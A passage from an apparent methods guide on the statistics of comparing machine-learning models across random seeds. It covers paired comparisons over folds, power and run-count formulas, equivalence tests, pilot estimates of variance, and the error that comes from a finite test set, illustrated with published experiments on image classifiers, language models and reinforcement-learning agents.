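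Sharing data splits usually helps far more, because the choice of training and test images affects scores more than the starting weights do, and a difficult test set tends to be difficult for both networks. For example, Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, trained a small image classifier with 61,000 weights to recognise six kinds of scene, with and without an extra stage of training on computer-generated images. Yadav divided 2,995 photographs into ten parts, called folds, and tested each network on one fold after training it on the other nine, with three seeds per fold.

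The extra stage lowered accuracy by 0.445 points, from 76.53% to 76.08%, about a third of the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.36 points. Among pairs of runs from the same arm and fold, 50 of 60 differed by more than 0.445 points. Yet the 95% interval for the difference between the arms, −0.807 to −0.084 points, excludes zero. The two arms' average scores were closely correlated across the folds (0.993), and the ten differences between them had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points.

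Yadav attributes this to hard folds being hard for both arms. That cannot be the whole explanation, because seed variation alone should have given the differences between independent arms a standard deviation of 1.11 points. The two arms probably shared some run-to-run variation because they had the same architecture and pre-trained starting point, which might not happen with two different architectures. Even in this experiment, the arms did not reliably share variation. For a larger network, their correlation was 0.675, but the differences varied slightly more than independent seeds would predict. Detecting the small gap also required averaging over seeds, since no single seed's interval excluded zero.

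Yadav's interval includes a correction that any comparison over folds needs. Two training sets in a ten-fold design share eight of their nine folds, so the ten differences are not independent. Nadeau and Bengio's method replaces the usual standard error, s_d × √(1/10), with s_d × √(1/10 + 1/9), which makes the interval 1.45 times as wide. *Beyond Differences* (2026), a paper on estimating treatment effects, applies a related correction to repeated random splits. On one of its measures, the draw of test data accounted for a median of 88% of the variance of the paired differences. Pairing therefore does not remove all the effects of the split, because one method may suit a particular test set better than the other.

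On a benchmark with one fixed split, such as CIFAR-10, both networks are tested on the same images in every run. Any difficulty that affects all networks equally therefore cancels out of the difference between their means, and pairing runs by seed removes little additional variation. Welch's interval is the natural choice for comparing two architectures on such a benchmark.

### Detectable, large enough, likely to win

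An interval that excludes zero shows that two arms are detectably different. Whether the difference is large enough to matter depends on the smallest gap that would justify switching, which the researcher should fix in advance. If that minimum is 0.2 points, the example with 25 runs per arm remains undecided, because its interval of 0.02 to 0.58 includes gaps on both sides of 0.2. (An interval that includes zero does not prove the two networks equally good; that takes a separate test, described in the next section.)

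A third possible claim is that A will probably beat B when someone trains each of them once. If scores are normal and independent with the same σ, the probability of this is

P(A > B) = Φ( δ / (√2 σ) ),

where δ is the true gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of 0.3 points and a σ of 0.5, it is 66%. More runs make a gap easier to detect, but they do not change this probability. With σ = 0.15 points, 500 runs per arm would reliably detect a gap of 0.03 points, although the better network would win only 56% of single-run contests.

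In Reveron-Fonseca's second experiment, the three claims did not all hold. This time, the agent with memory was compared with a larger memory-free agent that received the current time step as an input. Over 20 seeds, the agent with memory led by 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The difference was detectable but far below the 15-point threshold set in advance for crediting the advantage to memory, and the agent with memory led on only 12 of the 20 seeds.

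Bouthillier and colleagues base a formal criterion on the third claim. They pair runs from the two arms, at random if the runs have no natural partners, and count the fraction of pairs in which A scores higher. A bootstrap over the pairs then gives a 95% interval for P(A > B). They declare A better if the lower limit is above 0.5, which makes chance alone an unlikely explanation, and the upper limit is above 0.75. If both arms' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ between their means. They chose 0.75 because it separated benchmark noise from typical published improvements in their five test cases, but they leave the final choice to the research community.

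The second condition requires only that the data do not rule out a probability above 0.75. With the 29 pairs that the paper recommends, 20 wins are enough for a positive verdict. The estimate is then 0.69, and the interval is about 0.52 to 0.86. A positive verdict therefore does not show that A wins three times out of four.

The paper uses simulations based on the variation measured in those five cases to compare this criterion with two common practices. The multi-run methods had 50 runs per arm. A false positive means declaring A better when the two arms are equally good, and a miss means failing to declare A better when P(A > B) exceeds 0.75.

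| Method | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each arm | about 10% | about 75% |
| Difference of averages against a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than using a single run because the threshold was about 2σ, the size of a typical published improvement. Averaging estimates a true gap of 1.5σ accurately, so the result usually falls below the threshold and is rejected, whereas a single noisy run sometimes exceeds it by luck. Bouthillier and colleagues identify the threshold as the main problem, and note that a t-test avoids it by adjusting to the variance and the number of runs. The 90% miss rate is therefore not evidence against comparing means. With 50 independent runs per network, Welch's interval would exclude zero more than 99% of the time at a true gap of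 0.95σ.

### For and against a significance threshold

*On variation and uncertainty* explains that when a two-sided test and a 95% interval for the difference use the same method, the p-value is below 0.05 exactly when the interval excludes zero. Researchers disagree about whether to make this a rule for what a paper may claim.

A decision rule is meant to restrain researchers who want their own network to win. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a deliberately strict one. A researcher trains the baseline and the new version with the same seeds and calculates the difference for each seed. The researcher may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the mean difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05. The sign-flip test assumes that, without a real effect, each difference was as likely to be negative as positive. It randomly reverses the signs of the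 differences many times and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

Du tried the rule with three seeds on six changes to image and text classifiers. The average gains were 0.64 to 1.82 points, but none met the rule's standard for a claim. None could have, because three differences have only eight combinations of signs and at least two of those are as extreme as the data, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. Du suggests that the protocol becomes useful from five seeds, but the smallest possible p-value is then 2/32, or 0.0625, which is still too high, so at least six seeds are needed.

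The experiment also cannot show that Du is right that ordinary tests claim too much. For one text classifier, Welch's test gave p = 0.003 for a gain of 1.03 points, a kind of result Du regards as optimistic. But the only comparisons with a known true difference of zero used identical programs with identical seeds, so the measured differences were exactly zero and give no information about either method's false positive rate. A method that never reports a significant difference would avoid false positives, but it would also miss every real improvement.

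A threshold is more persuasive when the researcher sets it before the experiment and the design gives a real gap a fair chance of meeting it. Yadav publicly registered the tests and their decision rules before the first training run. Reveron-Fonseca also set the 15-point threshold in advance, so the 3.3-point lead could not later be counted as a success for memory just because its interval excluded zero.

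The argument against using zero as a cut-off is that it reduces a continuous scale of evidence to a yes or no. Intervals of −0.01 to 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.41 points support almost the same conclusions, but only the second counts as significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* recommends using intervals to weigh the strength of evidence rather than as a cut-off, and warns against reading an interval that includes zero as "no effect". The cut-off also becomes easier to pass with more runs, even if the difference between the networks is trivial.

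These objections are strong enough that every comparison should report the gap and its interval, whatever the test result. In the invented example with five runs per arm, the interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.42 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Reporting only "no significant difference" would hide that the data are compatible with a lead of 0.4 points, more than twice the standard deviation of either arm.

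## How many runs a small accuracy gap needs

The interval in the invented example, −0.04 to 0.42 points, includes zero, and more runs would have narrowed it. Before training, a researcher can estimate how many runs are needed to detect a given gap. The estimate depends on the run-to-run standard deviation σ, the smallest gap δ the experiment should detect, and the power, which is the probability of detecting that gap if it is real.

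### The run-count formula

Suppose both arms have n independent runs and the same σ. The observed gap then varies around the true gap δ with a standard error of SE = σ√(2/n). If n is fairly large, the 95% interval excludes zero when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of experiments, the observed gap is larger than δ − 0.84 SE, because a normal variable exceeds the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The experiment therefore has 80% power when δ − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, or δ = 2.80 SE. Replacing SE with σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

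n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs per arm.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which is the accepted risk of detecting a gap between two equally good arms. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example of this error in *How Many Random Seeds?*, where they compared a reinforcement-learning algorithm with itself, using five seeds per arm, and got p = 0.031. The 0.84 comes from the conventional 80% power, which means missing one real gap in five. For 90% power it becomes 1.28, and the multiplier rises from 15.7 to 21.0. The factor of 2 appears because both arms contribute noise. The ratio σ/δ is squared because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

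The formula treats σ as known. When the researcher has to estimate it from the same runs, Student's t replaces 1.96, and adding one run per arm corrects for this almost exactly. With σ = 0.20 points, typical of small CIFAR-10 networks, the numbers are:

| True gap (points) | Formula | Runs per arm after the correction | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 15.7 | 17 | 34 |
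| 0.1 | 62.8 | 64 | 128 |

If the arms have different variances, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ². In a paired comparison, the required number of pairs is 7.85 × (σ_d/δ)², where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs.

Most researchers start from the number of runs they can do, so solving the formula for the gap is useful. The table gives the smallest gap that an experiment detects with 80% power, including the t correction.

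| Runs per arm | Smallest gap, in units of σ | σ = 0.10 points | σ = 0.20 points | σ = 0.46 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

An experiment with too few runs usually misses the gap and tends to overestimate it when it does detect it. With σ = 0.20 and five runs per arm, the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points is only about 29%. If both sample standard deviations are also 0.20, the observed gap must exceed 0.29 points for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Most experiments that detect the gap are therefore ones in which chance made it look larger.

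Far more runs are needed when scores vary more between seeds. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to language models that learn from rewards for correct answers. Their scores had a standard deviation (σ) of about 5 percentage points between seeds, so a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in that field, including many of Verma's own, were measured with too few runs to pass this calculation. A 2-point gain is 0.4σ here, so an image classifier with σ = 0.20 points would need the same 99 runs for a gap of 0.08 points.

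### How little a pilot says about σ

The formula needs a value for σ, and the obvious way to get one is a pilot, a few preliminary runs. But a standard deviation from a few runs is very imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% confidence interval for σ:

| Pilot runs | 95% interval for σ | Required runs, relative to the estimate from s |
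|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 0.27 to 39 times |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s | 0.58 to 2.1 times |

An error in estimating σ causes a much larger relative error in the run count, because the formula squares σ. The estimate s also tends to be too low, which leads to too few runs. It falls below σ in 63% of three-run pilots and 59% of five-run pilots.

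*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) bases its run counts on a pilot of three identical fine-tuning runs of a language model. Two runs scored near 76 and one scored 68.7, so the paper estimates σ at about 4.4 points. At 90% power, it calculates that its largest effect, 6.3 points, needs about 11 runs per arm and that an effect of 3.2 points needs about 40. The arithmetic is correct, but the 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 28 points, so the larger effect could need anywhere from about 4 to 400 runs per arm. The paper suggests that the low score was an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. If so, the formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, would be a poor guide even if σ were known precisely.

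Three runs can also score almost the same by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two tasks, this happened with the first three runs, so the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3. A researcher who had stopped at three runs would have concluded that these tasks needed very few.

Colas and colleagues ran a pilot comparing two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm on a simulated running task, with five seeds each. The mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs per variant would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time, and one with ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. When they used ten runs per variant, they obtained p = 0.0037. However, their power calculation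 is for a one-sided test, which counts only a gap in the expected direction. Based on the same pilot figures, a two-sided 95% interval would need about 13 runs per variant for a similar miss rate.

Colas and colleagues also show that underestimating σ leads to too few runs. A five-run pilot can easily put σ at 60% of its true value. For a gap of 0.9σ, this error reduces the calculated requirement from 17 runs to 7. They therefore advise at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the experiment than the formula gives. That is sensible for a simulated runner, but 20 pilot runs of a large image classifier may take more compute than the whole planned experiment.

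Another weakness of the example is that Colas and colleagues also used the pilot to set the gap to be detected. Researchers tend to follow up pilots that look promising, and chance has often enlarged the gap in those pilots. It is safer to set δ to the smallest improvement that would matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends doing this for paired comparisons and using a pilot of about ten seeds only to estimate the standard deviation of the differences.

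Adding runs until the 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes zero raises the overall risk above 5%, because each look at the data gives another chance for a false detection. The ordinary interval is valid if the researcher fixes the number of runs before looking at the gap.

### Showing that two networks are equally good

A researcher who claims that an activation function does as well as one that needs more compute has to show that the gap in accuracy is too small to matter. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small experiment produces such an interval for almost any pair of networks.

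Equivalence testing can show that the gap between two arms is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The usual method, two one-sided tests, starts by assuming that the arms differ by at least m. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of −m or lower, and the other whether they rule out a gap of +m or higher, each at the 5% level. The arms count as equivalent only if the data rule out both ranges, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has a 5% risk of error.

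The two invented arms with five runs each had a gap of 0.19 points and a 90% interval of 0.00 to 0.38. With a margin of 0.2 points, this interval does not show that they are equivalent, and the 95% interval did not show that they differ. In a large experiment, two arms can be detectably different and still equivalent. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for the MultiBERTs language models on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 90% interval for the gap was 0.28 to 0.52 points, which excludes zero but is well inside a margin of 1 point.

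The run count follows from similar reasoning. The observed gap has to be closer to zero than m − 1.645 SE. If the true gap is zero, this happens 80% of the time when m − 1.645 SE equals 1.28 SE, because 10% of the distribution then lies beyond each limit. The result is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (σ/m)² ≈ 17.1 × (σ/m)² runs per arm,

again plus about one run for small samples. With σ = 0.20, a margin of 0.2 points takes about 18 runs per arm and a margin of 0.1 takes about 70. These figures assume that the arms are exactly equal, which is the most favourable case.

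Knopov and Shvai applied an equivalence test to a published comparison. Knopov had trained a type of image classifier with two methods, two runs each, and measured how well each network told CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. The mean AUROCs were 0.7022 and 0.7079, a gap of 0.0056, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The 90% interval for the gap ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range allowed by the margin, so the test could not establish equivalence.

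In simulations with the pooled standard deviation of 0.0080, two runs per arm certified equivalence only about 3% of the time. The half-width of the interval would typically be 0.023, more than twice the margin, so only runs that agreed unusually well could have passed. If the methods were exactly equal, reaching 80% would take twelve runs per arm. If the true gap were the observed 0.0056, twelve runs per arm would succeed only 36% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 42 per arm. All these figures depend on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the requirement of twelve runs could be anywhere from 4 to several hundred, or even thousands under a different approximation.

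They then checked the formula on the 1,000 training runs of one small CIFAR-10 network, described earlier for their long lower tail. They drew both arms from these runs, so the true gap was zero. For a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gave twelve runs per arm and a predicted success rate of 83%, and the actual rate was 79%. For a margin of 1 point, it gave 33 runs per arm, and 80% of the experiments succeeded. When they shifted one arm so that the gap equalled the margin, the test wrongly certified equivalence at most 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With fewer than about eight runs per arm, the formula underestimated the success rate, because small samples seldom included one of the very bad runs. The formula is therefore reasonably accurate even for scores that are clearly not normally distributed, provided σ is known.

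The formula did less well when σ came from a pilot. Knopov and Shvai drew five pilot runs per arm, applied the formula and then drew fresh runs for the test. The success rate was 66% for the wider margin and 60% for the narrower one, rather than 80%, because two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Their remedy replaces the pilot estimate of the variance with an upper 80% confidence limit. With two pilot arms of five runs each, this multiplies s² by about 1.7. It raised the success rates to 80% and 78% but required about one and a half times as many runs in total. The adjustment still needs far fewer runs than a 20-run pilot. The test covered only one collection of networks, but the reasoning also applies to experiments that look for a difference.

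MultiBERTs gave a similar result where the spread was small. On SST-2, a task that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, σ was 0.49 points. With five runs per arm, the test showed equivalence within 1 point 80% of the time, as predicted. On RTE, a small dataset on which fine-tuning is unstable, σ was 6.1 points. Showing equivalence within 1 point there would take 636 runs per arm, and even a 5-point margin would take 27.

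One of their comparisons tested GELU against tanh, an older S-shaped activation function, in the small CIFAR-10 network, using ten pairs of runs with matching seeds. The mean accuracy gap was 0.12 points, with a 90% interval of −0.56 to 0.81, so the two are equivalent within 1 point. An experiment with two or five pairs would very likely have missed this, since only 2% of the possible sets of two pairs and 9% of the sets of five showed equivalence. However, these networks reach about 49% accuracy, so the result is of little use for choosing an activation function in a modern classifier.

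Rare failed runs are a particular problem for equivalence tests. If none of a handful of runs collapses, the test can find two configurations equivalent even though their true means differ by more than the margin.

### Getting more from expensive runs

When researchers cannot do seventeen runs per arm, several methods can get more information from fewer runs. Each relies on an assumption that the researchers should state.

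A researcher can train one baseline many times and assume that every variant's results vary as much. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) did this for the language model T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Repeating the training of all its dozens of versions would have taken too much compute, so they trained the baseline ten times from scratch and applied its standard deviations to the other versions. On the average score for GLUE, a set of language tasks, the standard deviation was 0.235 points.

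Borrowing a value for σ helps, but only to a limited extent, because it does not reduce the noise in the scores. With three runs per arm, a researcher can detect a gap of 2.3σ if σ is known, compared with 3.1σ if it has to be estimated from those runs. With one run per arm, the researcher can detect a gap of about 4σ if σ is known, but cannot compute a confidence interval if it is not.

Raffel and colleagues printed in bold every score within two standard deviations (2σ) of the best. This is too lenient as a test of difference, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. Two equally good variants, each trained once, would differ by more than 2σ about 16% of the time. The borrowed σ must also be for the same metric. On one GLUE-style task with only 56 validation examples, the baseline's standard deviation was 3.2 points, almost fourteen times that of the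 GLUE average.

Borrowing a standard deviation from earlier experiments is riskier when the training recipe changes. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested new activation functions in the T5 architecture. A gated linear unit (GLU) multiplies two linear transformations of the input, after passing one of them through an activation function. GEGLU uses GELU as that function, and SwiGLU uses Swish. Shazeer fine-tuned each network once and listed the standard deviations from the original T5 experiments under the results. But Shazeer had removed dropout from pretraining and fine-tuned on all the tasks together. With these changes, the same ReLU network scored 72.76 instead of 71.36 on SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tasks. The mean had moved by more than three standard deviations, so the spread may also have changed.

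If the run-to-run standard deviation s, estimated from ten runs, applies to both models, the 95% interval for the difference between two single runs is about ±3.2s. SwiGLU's 1.80-point lead over ReLU on SuperGLUE is convincing because it exceeds the margin of ±1.33 points there. Its 0.56-point lead on GLUE is within the margin of ±0.75 points, so it is not convincing.

**Measuring the spread on short runs.** For the pretraining results, Shazeer took a different approach and trained each of eight networks four times for an eighth of the full schedule, then once in full. The score was log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

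| Activation | Mean of four short runs (standard deviation) | One full run |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (no activation) | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

Averaging the eight variances gives a pooled standard deviation of 0.0055, with 3 degrees of freedom from each network and 24 in total. If full runs vary as much as short ones, the 95% interval for the difference between two full runs is ±0.016. GEGLU's lead of 0.044 over ReLU is far outside that range, and so are the leads of SwiGLU, ReGLU and the bilinear version. ReLU's differences from GELU, Swish and plain GLU are within it, as is the difference of 0.003 between GEGLU and SwiGLU. (Comparing eight networks at once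 calls for a somewhat wider interval, but the four large leads would survive that.)

Short runs are safer for estimating a standard deviation than for ranking variants. GELU beat ReLU by 0.014 in the short runs, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.023, but it was 0.002 worse after the full schedule. The standard deviation may also change with run length. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, it was almost three times as large after 4 epochs as after 64, which suggests that short runs are more likely to overstate σ than to understate it. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) used the same design with five short runs per variant and also found that GEGLU and SwiGLU improved on ReLU.

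A researcher who compares eight activation functions with three runs each can pool all eight standard deviations. This gives a comparison between any two functions 16 degrees of freedom instead of 4 and lowers t from 2.78 to 2.12, which makes the average interval about a fifth narrower without any extra runs. Pooling assumes that all the networks have the same σ, which is plausible for similar activation functions in one architecture but less so across architectures. In Huang's 50-run experiments, ViT-Tiny varied almost twice as much as ConvNeXt-Tiny on CIFAR-10. A pooled interval would be too narrow for comparisons between the more variable networks and too wide for those between the more stable ones.

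A factorial design tests several changes together, so each run can provide information about all of them. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five on/off changes to a small language model, including a new optimiser and layers that send each word to a few specialised sub-networks. Sengupta chose 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with every change on in half of them, and trained each combination with two seeds.

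Each change is therefore present in 16 of the 32 runs and absent from the other 16. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 96 runs, 16 for the baseline and 16 for each change. The pooled standard deviation, which includes three extra runs of one combination, was 0.0036 nats (units of prediction error), and the standard error of each effect was 0.0013 nats. Four of the changes reduced the error by between 0.019 and 0.098 nats. The fifth, a gate on the attention layers, changed it by 0.002 nats, which is within the noise.

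A factorial design estimates the average effect of a change across the other settings, which may not be the effect the researcher wants. Added to the plain baseline, the gate reduced the error by 0.019 nats in the one seed tested. Its average effect across the combinations was close to zero, so at least one of the other changes must have altered its effect. Because only half of the combinations were run, the design also cannot separate the gate's effect from a joint effect of the other four changes, and repeating the runs does not help. Sengupta has to assume that such joint effects are negligible. The standard error also assumes independent runs, but configurations with the same seed received identical batches of data.

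Sengupta still needed the repeats. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the scatter of the effects, using a standard method that assumes most effects are zero. The resulting standard deviation was about 0.020 nats, nearly six times too high, so Sengupta missed one of the four real improvements.

Huang's adjustment by early validation loss narrowed most intervals with 50 runs per arm and widened all of them with ten. If the loss a third of the way through training has a correlation of ρ with final accuracy, the adjustment removes a fraction ρ² of the variance. Estimating the relationship from n runs adds back a fraction of roughly 1/n, so the adjustment helps only if ρ² is larger than 1/n. It began to help at about 15 runs with ViT-Tiny but did not help with ResNet-18 even at 50.

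The largest improvement narrowed the interval by 8.8%, about as much as 20% more runs would. Huang fitted the relationship separately in each arm, because a shared fit could remove part of the real difference between the networks. The researcher also has to choose the log statistic in advance. When Huang let a program search hundreds of statistics for the one most correlated with accuracy, the variance rose in six of the nine cases, by up to 41%.

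Since the run count depends on σ², a training recipe that gives more consistent results needs far fewer runs. Verma reports that training with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to six or seven. But the result then applies only to networks trained with 4-bit numbers, and the ranking might be different at full precision.

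### Why there is no standard number of seeds

Conventions such as "three seeds" or "five seeds" fix n regardless of σ and δ. The following table applies the run-count formula to four of Huang's measurements, assuming that the competing arm has the same σ.

| Network and data | σ (points) | Runs per arm for a gap of 1 point | For a gap of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 2 | 8 |
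| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 3 | 24 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 0.46 | 5 | 84 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 9 | 188 |

Three seeds are enough to detect a 1-point gap in the first two rows, but far too few to detect a 0.2-point gap in any row. The first and last rows describe the same family of network trained on different datasets.

The number of runs needed also depends on the metric. In experiments with grid-world agents, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that a three-seed pilot could have supported only gaps of about 20 points or more. If the metric was whether a run had learned the task within a fixed amount of training, a 10-point difference would take 93 seeds and a 5-point difference would take 369. Reducing each run to a yes or no discards most of the information in its score.

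Even within one benchmark, some tasks need many more runs than others. In *CRAX*, seeds beyond the fifth narrowed the interval little on most tasks. But with ten seeds, the relative width of the interval was still around 30% on three tasks, compared with around 5% on two others.

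## What an interval over seeds leaves out

Adding runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from whatever differs between them. If five runs use different seeds but the same training images, test images and learning rate, their 95% confidence interval covers only the effect of the seed. Other test images or a better learning rate could change the gap between two arms by more than the interval allows, and a hundred extra runs with the same setup would not reveal this.

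### The gap on these images and the gap on new ones

The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are a sample, so a network's accuracy on them differs by chance from its accuracy on all images of that kind. If a trained network labels a random image correctly with probability p, its accuracy on m random images has a standard error of

√[ p(1 − p) / m ].

By the binomial formula, the standard error from the finite test set is 0.24 points at 94% accuracy on 10,000 images, and 0.18 points at 80% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Both are larger than the usual run-to-run standard deviations on those benchmarks, which are around 0.15 and 0.10 points.

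Repeated training removes only part of this error. Averaging over runs smooths out disagreement between runs about individual images. But some images are misclassified in nearly every run, and a test set with many of them lowers all the scores together. Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs allow the two parts to be separated because they show how often networks get each image wrong. At Jordan's mean accuracy of 94.42%, the binomial standard error is 0.23 points, a variance of 0.053. Disagreement between runs accounts for 0.021 of that variance. The remaining 0.032, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.18 points, comes from which images are in the test set, and more runs do not reduce it.

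| Runs | Standard error over runs (points) | Standard error for accuracy on new images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 |

A comparison is in a better position than a single mean, because images that are equally hard for both arms cancel out of the gap. What remains is that one network may suit this particular set of images better than the other does. Knopov and Shvai point out that this leftover effect does not shrink with more runs and is invisible to the run-to-run standard deviation. For m test images and n runs per arm, the squared standard error of the gap on new images is

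SE² = v/m + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/n.

The quantity v is the variance across images of the difference between the two arms' success rates, where an image's success rate in an arm is the share of runs that label it correctly. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first term alone contributes 0.1 points to the standard error with 10,000 images. With 25 runs per arm and σ = 0.15, the ordinary interval for the gap is about ±0.09 points, but the interval for new images is about ±0.2.

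Anyone who has saved the predictions can estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test images without more training. For each image, they subtract the share of B's runs that were right from the share of A's, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √m, where m is the number of test images. Because the shares come from a limited number of runs, the result also includes random variation in how those runs did on individual images. It leaves out only real differences in quality between runs.

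In Knopov and Shvai's view, benchmark comparisons are usually about the gap on the given test set, and an interval over runs is correct for that purpose. But papers tend to make broader claims, such as that GELU is more accurate than ReLU in general, not just on the fixed set of images in CIFAR-10. Resampling test images supports a claim about new images from the same source, but neither resampling nor more runs can show that the gap would hold on a different benchmark.

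Reveron-Fonseca measured all of these effects in the comparison of grid-world agents with and without memory, where the maps take the place of test images. Each of the 60 trained agents played 64 test maps three more times with its weights fixed. From those replays, Reveron-Fonseca split the variance of an arm's mean score into four terms:

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × map)/(S·M) + σ²(replay)/(S·M·R) + σ²(map)/M,

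for S seeds, M maps and R replays. The last term has no S in it. For the agent without memory, that term alone makes an interval of ±7.4 points with 64 maps, so no number of seeds could bring the interval for new maps down to ±5. Hard maps partly cancel in the gap between the two agents. Even so, an interval of ±5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim is about these 64 maps and 178 if it is about new ones. More maps would help much more than more seeds.

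The replays also show how much of the apparent difference between seeds is evaluation noise. It made up 25% of the between-seed variance for the gap in success rates. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, it made up 76%, and replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. This noise arises in programs that sample their actions or words at random. It doesn't arise in image classifiers, which give the same labels every time they are run on the same images, apart from rounding differences.

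### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

If two runs of the same training recipe score 94.2% and 94.7% on CIFAR-10, the second network may be more accurate in general, or only on the 10,000 test images. To distinguish these possibilities, Jordan's 2024 ICLR paper uses 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths, from 0 to 64 epochs.

When the test images were split in half, the 64-epoch networks that did best on one half were hardly better than average on the other. The single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

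Jordan then looked at individual images. One test image was labelled correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If errors on the two were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. When errors on all images are unrelated in this way, a network's score is like the total from thousands of separate coin flips, and no network is better than another. A real difference in quality would make a good network right on many images at once, which adds variance. Jordan therefore estimates the real variance by subtraction:

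σ²(true) ≈ s² − (1/m²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where s is the standard deviation of accuracy on the test set and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. For 64 epochs, s is 0.149 points and the estimated true standard deviation is only 0.033. About 95% of the networks therefore have a true accuracy within 0.07 points of the average, although their test scores span 1.4 points.

It may seem odd that equally good networks disagree so much. Jordan's explanation starts from an observation by other researchers that groups of identically trained networks are well calibrated: if 30% of runs call an image a cat, about 30% of such images really are cats. Take a task with two classes and an image that a share q of the runs puts in class 1. Calibration means that the image belongs to class 1 with probability q. The expected error rate on it is then 2q(1 − q), while the variance of a single run's error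 is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Adding up over m images gives a run-to-run variance of about

(error rate) / (2m).

For a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, the predicted standard deviation between runs is 0.16 points, whereas the binomial formula gives 0.22. Jordan tested the prediction on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks in run-to-run variance. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance.

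Similarly, on ImageNet, the estimated true standard deviation is at most 0.07 points over 1,000 runs of ResNet-18. The limited number of test images also explains why the 100 ResNet-50 networks of Wightman and colleagues varied more on ImageNet-V2, which has a fifth as many images as the validation set. If this were the only source of variation, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √5, from 0.10 points to 0.22, and the measured standard deviation was 0.23.

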